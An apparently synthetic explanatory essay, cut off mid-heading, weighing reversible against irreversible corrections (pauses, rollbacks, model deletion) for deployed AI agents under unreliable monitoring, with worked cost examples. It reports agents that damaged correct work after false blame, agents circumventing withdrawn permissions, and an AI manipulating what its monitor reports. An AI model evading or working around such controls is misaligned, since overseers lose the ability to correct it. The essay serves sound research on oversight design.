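# Should corrections to deployed AI systems be limited to reversible ones when monitoring is unreliable?

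## The operator's decision and what unreliable monitoring does to it

The operator is the organisation in charge of a deployed AI system, and it usually keeps some means of stopping or repairing that system. A correction is any action the operator takes on the running system to stop or repair misbehaviour, from slowing the system down for an afternoon to erasing its model. A correction is reversible if the operator can afterwards restore the system to its earlier state within a stated time and at a stated cost. It is irreversible if nothing the operator does later can undo its effect on the system, as when a company deletes the only copy of a model.

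Operators seldom know at once, and for certain, that a system has developed a fault, meaning the misbehaviour or loss of reliability that a correction should end. If they did, choosing between a reversible and a permanent correction would be fairly easy. Instead they rely on a monitor, which may be software, a human reviewer or an outside complaint, and monitors report late, miss faults and raise false alarms. Some argue that operators should therefore use only reversible corrections, because these preserve option value (the value of keeping a choice open until more is known). Others hold that some faults are grave enough to justify a permanent correction. Another approach is prevention, which means removing a dangerous permission or ability before the system can use it. A fourth is to make corrections more severe as the evidence gets stronger.

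### An agent, an alarm and six corrections

In a hypothetical case, a household insurance company runs an AI agent, a language model that can operate software by itself, on its customer records. The agent changes addresses, merges duplicate accounts, pays small refunds and writes to customers. The company fine-tuned the model (trained an existing one further on its own data) and holds the only copy of the result. Once a day, a separate program checks a sample of the agent's work. One day this program raises an alarm that the agent seems to be merging the accounts of different people with similar names, but nobody yet knows whether this is true.

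The company could do any of the following.

| Correction | What the company does | What it takes to undo |
|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | Caps the agent at 20 record changes an hour | Change one setting, then clear the backlog |
| Withdrawn permission | Takes away access to the merge function | Give the access back; staff merge accounts by hand in the meantime |
| Pause | Stops the agent altogether | Restart it, which takes minutes if the company saved its settings and queue |
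| Rollback | Returns the agent to last month's saved version | Reload the newer version, provided the company kept it |
| Retraining | Trains the model further so that it stops matching on names alone | Reload the old model, provided the company kept it; more training will not reliably recreate it |
| Permanent deletion | Erases the only copy of the model | Nothing: a new training run on the same data produces a different model |

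Rollback and retraining are reversible only if someone decided beforehand to keep a copy of the version being replaced. A company that overwrites each version to save disk space makes both corrections permanent, perhaps without realizing it.

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a framework from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, is an early statement of the operator's problem. O'Brien, Ee and Williams argued that tests before release will not find every danger, and that new tools and techniques can make a model more capable afterward. They therefore recommended that developers prepare corrections in advance, much as security teams prepare for break-ins, with a plan covering preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery. They sorted the possible corrections into five groups: limits on particular users, limits on how often anyone may call the model,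 limits on its capabilities, limits on its permitted uses, and shutdown.

O'Brien and colleagues sorted corrections by what each one restricts, not by whether the operator can undo it, so their shutdown group includes both reversible and permanent measures. A company can reverse taking a model off the market by putting it back on sale, but decommissioning may mean deleting or physically destroying the data. They wanted an extremely high bar for bringing back a model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe, and named decommissioning as one alternative where no sound fix exists.

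Two of their cautions apply to the table. The first is that a common form of retraining, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it towards the ones they prefer, steers the model away from dangerous outputs without removing the underlying ability. The insurer could therefore retrain its model, lose the old version, and still have the fault. The second is that corrections work only while the operator controls access to the model. If a thief has copied it, or the developer has published it for anyone to download, deleting the company's own copy leaves the others in place.

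### Undoing the correction, the action and the harm

In this case, "Can it be undone?" could refer to what the company does to the agent, what the agent did to the records, or what the customers suffered, and the answer could easily be different for each.

The company pauses the agent at ten in the morning and restarts it at six in the evening with the same model, permissions and queue, which completely undoes the correction. During those eight hours, though, hundreds of customers could not change an address or get a refund, and one lost a flat because she could not show the landlord proof of cover that day. Restarting the agent does not get her the flat, so calling a pause reversible describes only the state of the system, not the effects on customers.

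O'Brien and colleagues warned that shutting a model down could lead to loss of life in some industries, and proposed that developers and their customers agree beforehand to fall back on an older model, ordinary software or human staff. They also expected shutdowns to become more disruptive. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta pulled its science model Galactica after three days, before many businesses had come to depend on either. A company whose model is built into many other products will hesitate longer to withdraw it.

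The agent's own actions need a separate assessment. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* lists payments, deleted or overwritten data and sent messages as irreversible, and work inside a closed test environment as reversible. Here too, the insurer can split a wrongly merged account only if it has a backup, and it cannot recall a letter that has been sent.

*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues, 2026) adds a class of compensable actions between reversible and irreversible ones. An overpaid refund is compensable, for example, if the company can recover the money with a later charge. An engineer assigns each action to a class in advance, and a control program checks every consequential action just before it takes effect, applying stricter rules to irreversible ones. The researchers tested the design on 42 scripted cases. In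 15 of them, an approval went out of date before the end; the control program held 14 of the affected actions in time and compensated for one that had already gone through. The comparison system was designed not to recheck approvals, so the result illustrates how the rules work but is weak evidence of how they would perform in a real business. Two of the four authors are also affiliated with Runctrl, a company that probably has a commercial interest in such controls.

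Bhadane and colleagues use "rollback" to mean recovering from the effects of an action. In the table, it means returning the system to an earlier saved version, which would not separate any merged accounts. The insurer may need both kinds of rollback.

Harm is the hardest of the three to reverse. Suppose one of the merged customers had moved to get away from a former partner of the same surname, and the agent printed her new address on a letter to him. The company can split the accounts within the hour, but he will still know where she lives. Deleting the model would not help her either. It could only protect later customers, and a pause protects them equally well while it lasts. O'Brien and colleagues made a similar point with a graver example. Once a user has circulated a design for a dangerous pathogen, closing his account no longer contains that incident, though restrictions may still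 prevent another.

### Late reports, rare reports and false alarms

Monitoring can fail the insurer in three ways. Reports can be slow, arriving long after the fault began. They can be rare, with most faults, or an important share of them, going unreported because nobody checks often enough or the checks miss them. They can also be false alarms, which report a fault when there is none.

Slow reports are likely here because it is hard to establish whether a merge was correct. Two accounts in the name of A. Khan may belong to one person or to two, and the company may find out only weeks later, when a customer complains about a missing policy. In deployed systems generally, correct answers to check a system against are often late, expensive or missing, according to research cited in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US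 National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The report also describes logs scattered over many machines, with no complete record of an agent's actions in any one place. It draws on 87 papers and three workshops held in 2025, and it collects the problems practitioners describe without measuring how common they are.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) found that people, such as engineers and customers, reported 38.3% of the incidents it examined, and automated monitors reported the rest. An operator relying on software alone could have learned of that 38.3% late or not at all. These were cloud service incidents, and an agent that quietly merges the wrong accounts may well be harder to notice than a service that stops responding. Complaints also miss some errors, because the insurer's customers cannot complain about a merge they have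 not noticed. One participant in the NIST workshops expected people either to ignore automated requests for feedback or to answer them only when unhappy.

Human oversight does not reliably make up for poor monitoring. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat oversight as a signal-detection task in which overseers gather cues until they have enough evidence to justify stepping in. The cues must be available in time, and overseers must notice them and interpret them correctly. Gaube and colleagues point out that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive watching, and that targets which reward quick acceptance of an AI system's output make matters worse. As in radar and medical screening, overseers who require less evidence before raising an alarm catch more faults but also raise more false alarms, unless the cues improve.

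### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the agent has a 1% chance of being faulty at any given check. The monitor detects 90% of faults and raises a false alarm in 5% of checks when the agent has no fault. These numbers are invented, but a buyer of monitoring software might consider them fairly good.

Over 10,000 checks the agent has a fault at 100 and is sound at 9,900. The monitor raises an alarm at 90 of the 100, and at 5% of the 9,900, which is 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right:

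(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.0090 / 0.0585 ≈ 15%

The Tuesday alarm therefore has about a 15% chance of being right. A manager who hears that the monitor "catches 90% of faults" will probably guess a much higher figure, because it is easy to forget how many fault-free checks can produce false alarms. The monitor is still useful, because an alarm raises the chance of a fault from 1% to about 15%, and a check without an alarm lowers it to about 0.1% (10 missed faults in 9,415 such checks).

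If the insurer deleted its model at every alarm, it would destroy a model that had nothing wrong with it about 85 times out of 100. Pausing the agent at every alarm would be a mistake just as often, but each mistake would interrupt service for some hours.

Better detection hardly changes how often an alarm is right. If the monitor caught every fault, its alarms would be right 17% of the time. Cutting the original monitor's false alarm rate from 5% to 1% helps far more, raising the figure to 48%. An alarm is also more likely to be right when the agent is less reliable. If the chance of a fault at each check were 10%, the original monitor's alarms would be right two times in three.

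The cloud study gives a false-alarm rate of 11.0% for incidents that monitors detected and 6.6% for those that people detected. These figures are not comparable with the 5% above, because they appear to be shares of the reported incidents, while the 5% is a share of all checks on a sound system. The comparable figure for the insurer is 85%. Cloud service failures are probably more frequent and easier to recognise than mistaken merges, and both differences would lower the cloud study's share of false alarms.

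### How long a fault lasts

The delay is the time from the start of a fault until a correction takes effect. Suppose the insurer's monitor runs every 24 hours, a staff member needs 6 hours to review an alarm, and the technical team needs 2 more hours to act.

A fault may begin at any time between two checks, so on average it waits 12 hours for the next one. That check misses it 10% of the time, the one after misses it again 10% of the time, and so on. The average number of missed checks is 0.1 + 0.01 + 0.001 and so forth, or about 0.11, and each costs 24 hours, which adds 2.7 hours. Review and action add 8:

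12 + 2.7 + 6 + 2 ≈ 22.7 hours

The agent therefore goes on merging accounts and posting letters for nearly a day. Whether that is tolerable depends on how fast the harm grows. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software error. A correction after 22.7 hours, reversible or not, would have come too late to prevent that loss.

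The 2.7-hour figure assumes that each check is a fresh chance to catch the fault, which may well be false. A program that misses a certain kind of merge on Tuesday will probably miss it on Wednesday for the same reason. Suppose the monitor never detects one fault in ten, and a customer's complaint brings that fault to light after 30 days. The other nine take 20 hours on average, the tenth takes 728, and the mean delay rises to about 91 hours. A lack of variety among monitors may be one source of such blind spots, because it makes one monitor less likely to catch what another misses. The cloud study counted about 26 distinct monitors for every 100 monitor-reported incidents in generative AI services, against 74 in other cloud services.

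Checking more often shortens the delay but raises more false alarms. With hourly checks and the same error rates, the mean delay falls to 8.6 hours, nearly all of it review and action. The monitor then runs 8,760 times a year and raises about 434 false alarms, compared with 18 for daily checks. At 6 hours of review each, those false alarms take about 2,600 hours, more than one person's working year. Staff in that position stop taking alarms seriously, a problem that security teams call alert fatigue and that O'Brien and colleagues warned of in 2023. NIST's *New Report*, the agency's announcement of the findings by Rao and colleagues, lists how often to monitor among the open questions.

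The company could also let the alarm trigger the correction directly, without human review. Partnership on AI describes automated monitors that follow an agent's work in real time and either halt it or call a human. Automating the correction would save the insurer most of the 8 hours, but it would also mean acting on alarms that are right 15% of the time. A company can accept that if the automatic response is a short pause, but deletion would be hard to justify.

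### Waiting for an alarm or acting first

Everything so far describes a reactive strategy, in which the operator corrects the system only after the monitor raises an alarm. Under a proactive strategy, the operator acts without waiting for an alarm, either on a schedule or because it forecasts a problem. The insurer might reload a trusted version of the agent every Sunday night, whatever the monitor has reported, or pause the agent for the weekend when the company imports a rival's customer list full of duplicate names. Prevention is also proactive, as when the company decides at the outset that the agent will never merge accounts. Either strategy can use reversible or irreversible corrections, so when the operator should act is a separate question from which corrections it may make.

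The main argument for acting first is speed. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) apply a hazard analysis method from safety-critical engineering to systems that contain AI. They model the operator as a controller with a sensor that returns information and an actuator that carries out commands. Both the information and the commands may be wrong, missing or late. An operator can therefore receive a correct alarm in time and still fail, because the order to stop arrives too late or because nobody wants to switch off a system the business depends on. They also consider an AI system that manipulates what the sensor reports. This would make the delay calculation useless, since such a fault could pass any number of checks. They list ways control could fail but do not estimate how likely each one is.

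Barrett and colleagues reason that if an AI system acts faster than its controller can respond, the controller may have to act on predictions, but they add that predictions about a complex and fast system may be poor. Forecasts can also be false alarms, and if the insurer pauses its agent every time it expects trouble, it will lose service over problems that never occur. Waiting for an alarm causes delay, and it works only if the company knows how to respond to one. Participants in the NIST workshops said that the plan for responding was often unclear.

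## The case for allowing only reversible corrections

An operator could decide in advance to use only corrections that it can undo. Under this rule, the insurer may pause its agent, withdraw a permission or return to an older version while keeping the newer one, but it may never delete the only copy of its model. The argument for the rule is that an alarm is probably wrong and better evidence usually follows, so the company should be able to reverse whatever it does in response.

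### Option value

Economists first worked out this argument for land. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher studied activities with uncertain environmental costs and concluded that an efficient policy will generally restrict them somewhat. Claude Henry published a closely related result the same year.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the model in its simplest form. Someone owns a piece of land and can develop it now or wait until a second period to decide. She does not yet know whether the land will be worth more developed or preserved, but she will find out at the start of that period. Development is permanent, so she can use what she learns to choose between the two only if she has waited.

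Let P be the later benefit of preserved land and D the later benefit of developed land, both unknown today, and let E stand for the average over everything that might happen. An owner who will learn the truth before choosing can expect E[max(P, D)], the average of the better result in each case. An owner who has to choose without learning anything can expect only max(E[P], E[D]), the better of the two averages. The difference between them is the option value, which is never negative:

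option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D]) ≥ 0

This holds even for an owner who does not mind risk. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a forest owner who waits to learn whether her forest is valuable before deciding whether to clear it. If it is valuable, she keeps it and gets 320, rather than the 140 she would get from clearing it. If it is not, she clears it and gets 140, rather than the 60 she would get from keeping it.

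Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, set out what the 1974 results require. Future benefits must be uncertain, the decision must be irreversible, and the decision-maker must be able to learn more by waiting. In addition, either the choice must be all-or-nothing or benefits must rise linearly with the amount invested. Under these conditions, the prospect of learning makes waiting more attractive than it would otherwise be. Narain and colleagues write that this holds even when waiting has a cost, but in Fisher's version the owner still develops at once if the immediate gain is large enough.

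Economists have disagreed about whether the effect holds for choices of degree, such as how much of a forest to clear. Some earlier work suggested that it often fails, while Narain and colleagues argue that real exceptions are unusual. The insurer doesn't need to resolve this dispute, because its only options are to delete its model or keep it.

Deleting the model is like developing the land. Leaving the agent running and pausing it are both like waiting, because the company keeps the model either way. Option value is therefore a reason against deletion, but it does not help the company decide whether to pause the agent. For that, the company has to compare the downsides of pausing with those of leaving it running.

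### Three responses to the same alarm

Suppose the insurer gets an alarm, and the chance of a fault is the 15% worked out earlier. Leaving a faulty agent running will eventually cost the company £60,000 in wrong merges, and deleting a sound one will cost it £100,000 for a replacement. Pausing the agent for one working day costs £4,000, and by the end of the day staff know whether there is a fault. They can then restart a sound agent or get rid of a faulty one.

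| Response | Cost if there is a fault | Cost if there is none | Expected cost at 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 60 | 0 | 0.15 × 60 = 9 |
| Delete the model | 0 | 100 | 0.85 × 100 = 85 |
| Pause and investigate | 4 | 4 | 4 |

In these invented figures, pausing causes the smallest loss, and deletion causes more than 20 times as much. The figures favor pausing in some ways. They assume a faulty model is worthless, so deleting one loses nothing, and they omit any harm that continues during the pause.

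The pause does not depend on the chance being exactly 15%. If p is the probability of a fault, pausing costs less than doing nothing when

4 < 60p, so p > 0.067

and less than deletion when

4 < 100(1 − p), so p < 0.96

The pause is therefore the best response whenever the chance of a fault is between about 7% and 96%. Even if a manager is 90% sure that the agent is faulty, deletion has an expected loss of 10, compared with 4 for a day's pause. If she could not pause, she would do better to delete the model at any probability above 62.5%, the point at which doing nothing and deleting have the same expected loss.

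The range narrows as the cost of a pause rises. At a cost of 20, it runs from 33% to 80%, and above 37.5 a pause is never the best response. An operator whose customers cannot manage without the service for a day might well face costs that high.

### What the company has to learn during the pause

The example so far assumes that the pause reveals whether the agent has a fault. If the company learns nothing from the pause, the chance of a fault is still 15% in the evening, and restarting the agent is still cheaper than deleting it. The company will therefore restart it, at a total cost of 4 + 9 = 13, compared with 9 if it had never paused. Fisher writes that postponing a decision would gain nothing if the decision-maker did not learn by waiting, and the OECD says the same of ignorance that nobody can resolve.

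Most investigations fall in between. Suppose a day's work settles the matter with probability q and otherwise provides no useful information. The expected cost of pausing is 4 + 9(1 − q), which is below 9 only if q is above 44%. The insurer's chance of settling the matter could easily be lower than that. A wrong merge may take weeks to come to light, so waiting eight hours for complaints would probably reveal very little. Calling the customers behind the last 50 merges would reveal much more. A company that adopts a reversible-only rule should therefore decide in advance who will investigate during a pause and how, so that it doesn't pay for pauses that don't help it decide.

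The company may also be able to investigate without pausing the agent, in which case a pause only prevents the harm the agent would do in the meantime. At a 15% chance of a fault, spending 4 to prevent that harm makes sense only if a faulty agent would do more than about 27 worth of damage during the day (4 / 0.15). A slow fault might do less. The company could then leave the agent running while staff telephone customers, or withdraw only the merge function, which would probably cost less than stopping everything. Neither choice endangers the model, so both are compatible with a reversible-only rule.

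Operators can prepare a series of corrective measures, which IBM's AGENTSAFE framework arranges as a "containment ladder". The operator first limits how often the agent can call its tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and in critical cases uses a kill switch from which the agent cannot recover. A strict reversible-only rule would allow every step except the kill switch. The developer is responsible for building these controls outside the agent's reasoning, so that the agent cannot tamper with them, and for including a way to redirect the agent mid-task without ending the job. The company that deploys the agent decides how serious an anomaly must be before each measure applies. Someone must also be responsible for reversing what the agent has already done.

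### Stopping and restarting

When an AI system is paused, someone has to decide when to restart it. Han and Boyle (2026) argue in *From Emergence to Reversibility* that stopping a system requires less evidence than restarting it, so when the evidence justifies a narrow emergency stop but not a restart, the operator should keep the restriction in place.

The insurer's figures give a similar result. A 7% chance of a fault is enough to pause the agent, so the company should restart it only when it is at least 93% sure that the agent is sound. One review can be enough to reach that level. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of faults and wrongly flags 5% of sound agents, and that her mistakes are independent of the monitor's. If she clears the agent, the chance of a fault falls from 15% to about 2%, and the company can restart it. If she flags it, the chance rises to 76%, still well short of the 96%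 needed to justify deletion. The company should then get another opinion before deleting the agent, if a third person could find something the first two checks missed.

Han and Boyle propose separating the right to restrict a system from the right to restore it. A restriction would take effect at once, with review afterwards, if the operator had authorised it in advance and it addressed a specified risk. Restoring the system would require new evidence and independent approval. At the insurer, a night-shift engineer could stop all merges on her own authority, but someone else would have to agree before they resumed. This should make people readier to stop the agent, because they would not have to persuade anyone first. It would also prevent a manager worried about the backlog from quietly switching the agent back on.

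They offer this as a default for debate, in a research agenda that contains no experiments. Its weakness is that whoever approves the restart will take the blame if the agent then misbehaves, but much less blame for leaving it off. If the approver takes 25 working days to sign, the pause, at a cost of 4 a day, costs as much as deleting a sound model. The approver therefore needs a deadline for deciding, as well as the power to refuse a restart.

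Han and Boyle focus mainly on groups of agents that learn and repair one another's failures, and they use "reversible" in their own sense. A group is reversible if a supervisor can take away one of its abilities, keep it away while the agents adapt, and later restore useful cooperation under fresh authority. In their example, agents plan and dispatch deliveries, and the supervisor closes a region by withholding new routes. Over time, some agents learn to keep old routes for reuse, and others learn to repair broken communication links. The next time the supervisor withholds new routes to close the region, the vehicles go there anyway. Han and Boyle would have the supervisor set up and test another control before the old one stops working, such as a gate that lets a vehicle leave only with a current authorisation for its region.

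The same thing could happen to milder corrections at the insurer. An agent that has lost its merge function might get much the same result by copying one customer's policies into another's account and closing the first account. Poor monitoring would make this workaround harder to spot. Han and Boyle call a restriction effective if it works given what has actually happened, and justified only if it would work under every history consistent with the records. An operator with incomplete logs may therefore have an effective restriction but be unable to show that it works.

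The paper supports starting with a stop that the operator can undo, but it does not support an absolute ban on irreversible corrections. If the supervisor cannot safely restore the system, continued restriction, permanent removal of the ability and shutdown are all legitimate outcomes under its argument. It leaves open what should happen if the evidence needed for a restart never arrives.

### Scoring a correction by how easily it can be undone

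Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, expressed reversibility as a number. Their system, GuardedAct, repairs backend services (the programs that run behind a website or app), not AI models. A language model proposes the repairs, and GuardedAct determines which can go ahead without human approval.

GuardedAct first tries each proposed repair on a simulated copy of the services. From this it estimates the repair's blast radius, B, which is larger when the repair slows down or breaks busier services for longer. It then calculates a rollback confidence:

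RC = 1 − (B / Bmax) × (1 − r)

Bmax is the largest blast radius among the repairs proposed for the same incident. The reversibility score, r, runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how easily engineers can undo a type of repair. Cai and colleagues based the scores on 30 past recoveries that they labelled by hand. Returning to an earlier configuration scored 0.90, rate limiting 0.45, shifting traffic elsewhere 0.30, draining a service of traffic 0.20 and restarting it 0.10. GuardedAct carries out a repair automatically if RC is at least 0.6, and otherwise sends it to a human.

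Take the repair with the largest blast radius in an incident, so that B / Bmax = 1. If it is a return to an earlier configuration, it passes:

1 − 1 × (1 − 0.90) = 0.90

If it is a restart, it goes to a human:

1 − 1 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.10

A restart can still pass if it affects little else. With a blast radius 30% of the maximum, it scores 1 − 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.73, and GuardedAct carries it out. GuardedAct therefore does not apply a reversible-only rule, since a small enough blast radius can make up for a repair being hard to undo. The score also depends on the other proposals, so a fairly disruptive restart could pass just because the language model had proposed something much worse for the same incident.

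A restart has the lowest reversibility score because restarting a backend service can lose what users were doing at the time and disrupt other services that rely on it. The insurer, however, can restart its paused agent in minutes. Operators therefore cannot reuse a list of reversible corrections from someone else's system, even if the corrections have the same names.

Cai and colleagues injected five types of fault into a demonstration social network and ran 500 trials. When the language model's repairs were applied directly, the network recovered in 64% of trials, and 25.6% of previously healthy services got worse. With GuardedAct, the network recovered in 87.4% of trials and 5.2% of healthy services got worse, but humans had to deal with 35% of the proposed repairs. Raising GuardedAct's threshold from 0.3 to 0.9 reduced the harm rate from 12% to below 2%, but it also reduced recovery from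 94% to 65% and sent 80% of repairs to humans. An operator who insists on near-certain reversibility may therefore leave more faults unrepaired.

GuardedAct also depends on the alarm being roughly right. It checks whether a repair would cause damage but does little to verify the diagnosis of which service is at fault. If the diagnosis names the wrong service, GuardedAct may automatically carry out a harmless repair, which is better than a harmful one but leaves the fault in place.

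### Agents that respond to false accusations

*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested what AI agents do when somebody falsely blames them for a problem. The agents were damaging their own work, and no operator was correcting an AI system, so the experiment bears on the insurer's decision only by analogy. But it shows how much damage a false alarm can cause when the recipient is free to act on it.

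The researchers wrote 365 tasks in six areas of work. Each scored run began with work they had verified as correct. Depending on the task, the agent had either inherited this work with saved evidence for it or just completed it. The agent then encountered a claim, in a message, a file or elsewhere in its surroundings, that the work had caused a fault. The workspace contained evidence in the work's favour, but the agent could not access the facts that would have settled the matter. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for the missing information. To measure damage, the researchers replayed a fixed set of later events, such as attempts to connect to a website, and counted how many failed.

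In one task, an infrastructure leader blamed a security certificate setting for a fault and asked the agent to fix it. GPT-5.6 Sol removed the setting even though it had written that there was no replacement certificate and that the removal would disable secure connections. Across 14 models running in Anthropic's Claude Code, the share of runs in which an agent damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Stronger models often did the damage after finding the evidence supporting the work, so giving the recipient of an alarm better information may not be enough to prevent this.

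Mao and colleagues then tried three safeguards on two of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, in four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools).

| Safeguard | How it works | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---|---|
| None | The agent acts as it sees fit | 41.89% |
| Evidence rule | Instructions tell the agent to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.15% |
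| Irreversible-action gate | The harness blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.91% |
| Live-signal gate | The same block, but only when the agent already seems to be accepting false blame or ignoring evidence | 10.82% |

The gate on irreversible actions cut damage by about 72%. Agents still accepted the false accusation in 23% of runs, but the gate stopped many of them from acting on it. An operator could apply the same gate to its own staff. Even if a bad alarm convinced a manager at the insurer, the company could require fresh evidence or a second signature before anyone deleted the model.

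The figures are seriously limited as evidence for a reversible-only rule because every accusation in the experiment was false. A safeguard that blocked all changes would have scored a perfect zero but would have been useless in a company whose agents sometimes make mistakes. These rates don't measure how many necessary corrections the gates would have delayed. The gates also required evidence for destructive actions rather than banning them, and Mao and colleagues counted rollbacks as destructive, although a reversible-only rule would allow many rollbacks.

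### The cost of pausing too often

A common worry about easy corrections is that people will use them too freely. If a pause disrupts little and anyone can undo it, staff may pause the agent at every alarm, restart it in the evening and never find out what is wrong. The worry is reasonable, because small disruptions add up.

With daily checks, the insurer's monitor raises about 18 false alarms and 3 genuine ones a year. Pausing for all 21 costs 84, including 72 for the false alarms. Ignoring them all would cost 180 (3 faults at 60 each), so pausing is still worthwhile. But in less than a year and a half, the pauses for false alarms cost as much as deleting a sound model. Each pause may also cost more as customers lose patience. If the cost rises above 9, a pause is no longer worthwhile when the chance of a fault is 15%.

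Hourly checks change the answer because they raise about 434 false alarms a year. Losing a day's worth of service to a pause at each one would cost 1,736, enough to replace 17 deleted models. If the agent still develops only three or four faults a year, fewer than one alarm in 100 will be right. That is far below the 7% at which a pause becomes worthwhile, so the company would do better to ignore a single hourly alarm than to pause for it. Only a correction that cost less than about 0.5 would be worth making at every alarm, such as holding new merges in a queue until somebody has looked at them.

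## The case for keeping irreversible corrections available

Waiting can do permanent damage, although the argument for reversible corrections assumes that it is safe. For example, a faulty agent might disclose one customer's address to another while staff investigate. If harm continues during the investigation, the company has to risk either losing a sound model or allowing harm that it cannot undo.

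### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

Environmental economists ran into this problem when they applied option value to pollution. In Arrow and Fisher's work on land, development was the irreversible step, so uncertainty was a reason to delay it. With pollution, it is less clear which choice is the cautious one. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, points out that a society still learning about a pollutant may want to emit less now in case the damage is permanent, but may also want to spend less on pollution controls now in case the money turns out to be wasted.

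Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis ignores sunk costs (money that can't be recovered), which makes it too favourable to acting, and permanent damage, which makes it too favourable to waiting. He also summarises Kolstad's models, which show that if pollution is permanent and controls have no sunk cost, a society that expects to learn faster should emit less at the start. If part of the cost is sunk, uncertainty can raise or lower early emissions.

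Pindyck's own model shows what tips the balance. A government can end emissions of a pollutant whenever it likes by paying a cost it will never recover. The harm done by each ton varies unpredictably over time, and the pollutant gradually fades. In the simplest version, the government should act once the yearly harm per ton reaches

threshold = [γ / (γ − 1)] × k × r × (r + δ)

Here k is the cost of permanently cutting emissions by one ton a year, r is the discount rate and δ is the rate at which the pollutant fades. The number γ is always above 1 and gets closer to 1 as future harm becomes more uncertain, which raises the threshold. In Pindyck's example, k is $6,667, r is 4% and δ is 2%, so the second part of the formula comes to $16. With uncertainty, γ is 2, which doubles the threshold to $32. Harm is currently $20 a ton, so acting at once would pass an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, but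 under Pindyck's rule it is better to wait.

If the pollutant never faded, the same formula would give a threshold of about $21, and the government would act almost immediately. Lasting damage therefore favours early action, while uncertainty and a large sunk cost together favour delay. For the insurer, a disclosed address is like a pollutant that never fades, whereas a wrong merge is like one that fades quickly, because staff can split the records next week.

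More uncertainty always leads to more delay in Pindyck's models. He explains that adopting a policy commits society to its costs permanently, while a short delay adds only a little more pollution. Similarly, the insurer loses the whole model if it deletes it, while another hour of investigation usually allows only one more hour of harm. This reasoning fails when most of the damage can happen within an hour, as it did at Knight Capital. It is also weaker for a company that can cheaply train a replacement, and Pindyck concedes that treating the whole cost as unrecoverable may be extreme.

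Other economists also avoid a general rule. Saphores and Carr, in *Pollution Reduction, Environmental Uncertainty, and the Irreversibility Effect*, find no simple irreversibility effect when uncertainty is small, because the two considerations work against each other. Sims, in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, writes that the economic irreversibility is often larger, and re-examines this for cases where society can still avoid a tipping point that triggers permanent damage. An operator has more reason to act early if it faces a similar tipping point, such as someone copying a dangerous model.

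### When a pause does not stop the harm

Suppose 40 brokers now run copies of the insurer's agent on their own computers. The company can pause the agent at its head office but not the brokers' copies. Its contracts allow it to recall the software, which erases the model everywhere.

A fault now costs 1,000 (in thousands of pounds) if the company does nothing, and 600 if it pauses only its own agent, because the brokers' copies keep merging accounts. Replacing a sound model still costs 100, and pausing a sound agent for a day still costs 4. The results are close, so the table uses the unrounded chance of a fault after an alarm, 15.4%.

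| Response | Cost if there is a fault | Cost if there is none | Expected cost at 15.4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1,000 | 0 | 154 |
| Pause and investigate | 600 | 4 | 96 |
| Remove permanently | 0 | 100 | 85 |

Permanent removal is now the cheapest response, even though the alarm is probably false. If p is the chance of a fault, removal costs less than a pause when

100(1 − p) < 600p + 4(1 − p)

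96 < 696p, so p > 0.138

The company should remove the model once the chance of a fault exceeds about 14%, compared with a threshold of 96% when a pause stopped all the harm.

The zero in the table assumes that removal reaches every copy and that the harm then stops. The alarm is also only just strong enough to justify removal. If the monitor raised false alarms in 6% of checks on a sound agent instead of 5%, the chance of a fault would be 13% and a pause would be better. A pause would also be better if a replacement model cost 115 or if the harm during a pause came to 500. An operator with only rough estimates of these figures could not tell which response was better.

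The calculation would not make a sensible standing policy either. With daily checks, the company would recall its software about 21 times a year, 18 of them because of false alarms. It would do better to improve the monitor or renegotiate the contracts.

Removal works better here because it reaches the brokers, but a pause that reached them would stop the harm just as well. A supporter of the reversible-only rule could reasonably reply that the company should have kept the power to suspend every copy. The case for permanent corrections therefore depends on what can go wrong even after every copy has been paused.

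### Lifting a pause too early

The company may restart the agent before it has enough evidence that the agent is sound. In the original example, one clean review was enough to justify a restart, because it lowered the chance of a fault to about 2%. With the brokers involved, a pause costs less than doing nothing when

600p + 4(1 − p) < 1,000p, so p > 0.01

A single clean review is therefore no longer enough. A second would lower the chance to about 0.2%, but only if the two reviewers' mistakes were independent. Two people reviewing the same week's merges will probably miss the same slow fault. Meanwhile the backlog grows, and managers will want to restart after the first review.

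Deletion rules out an early restart, but it also prevents the company from restoring a model that turns out to have been sound. Requiring separate approval for restarts, as Han and Boyle propose, guards against an early restart while keeping the model recoverable.

### Harm that returns when a restriction ends

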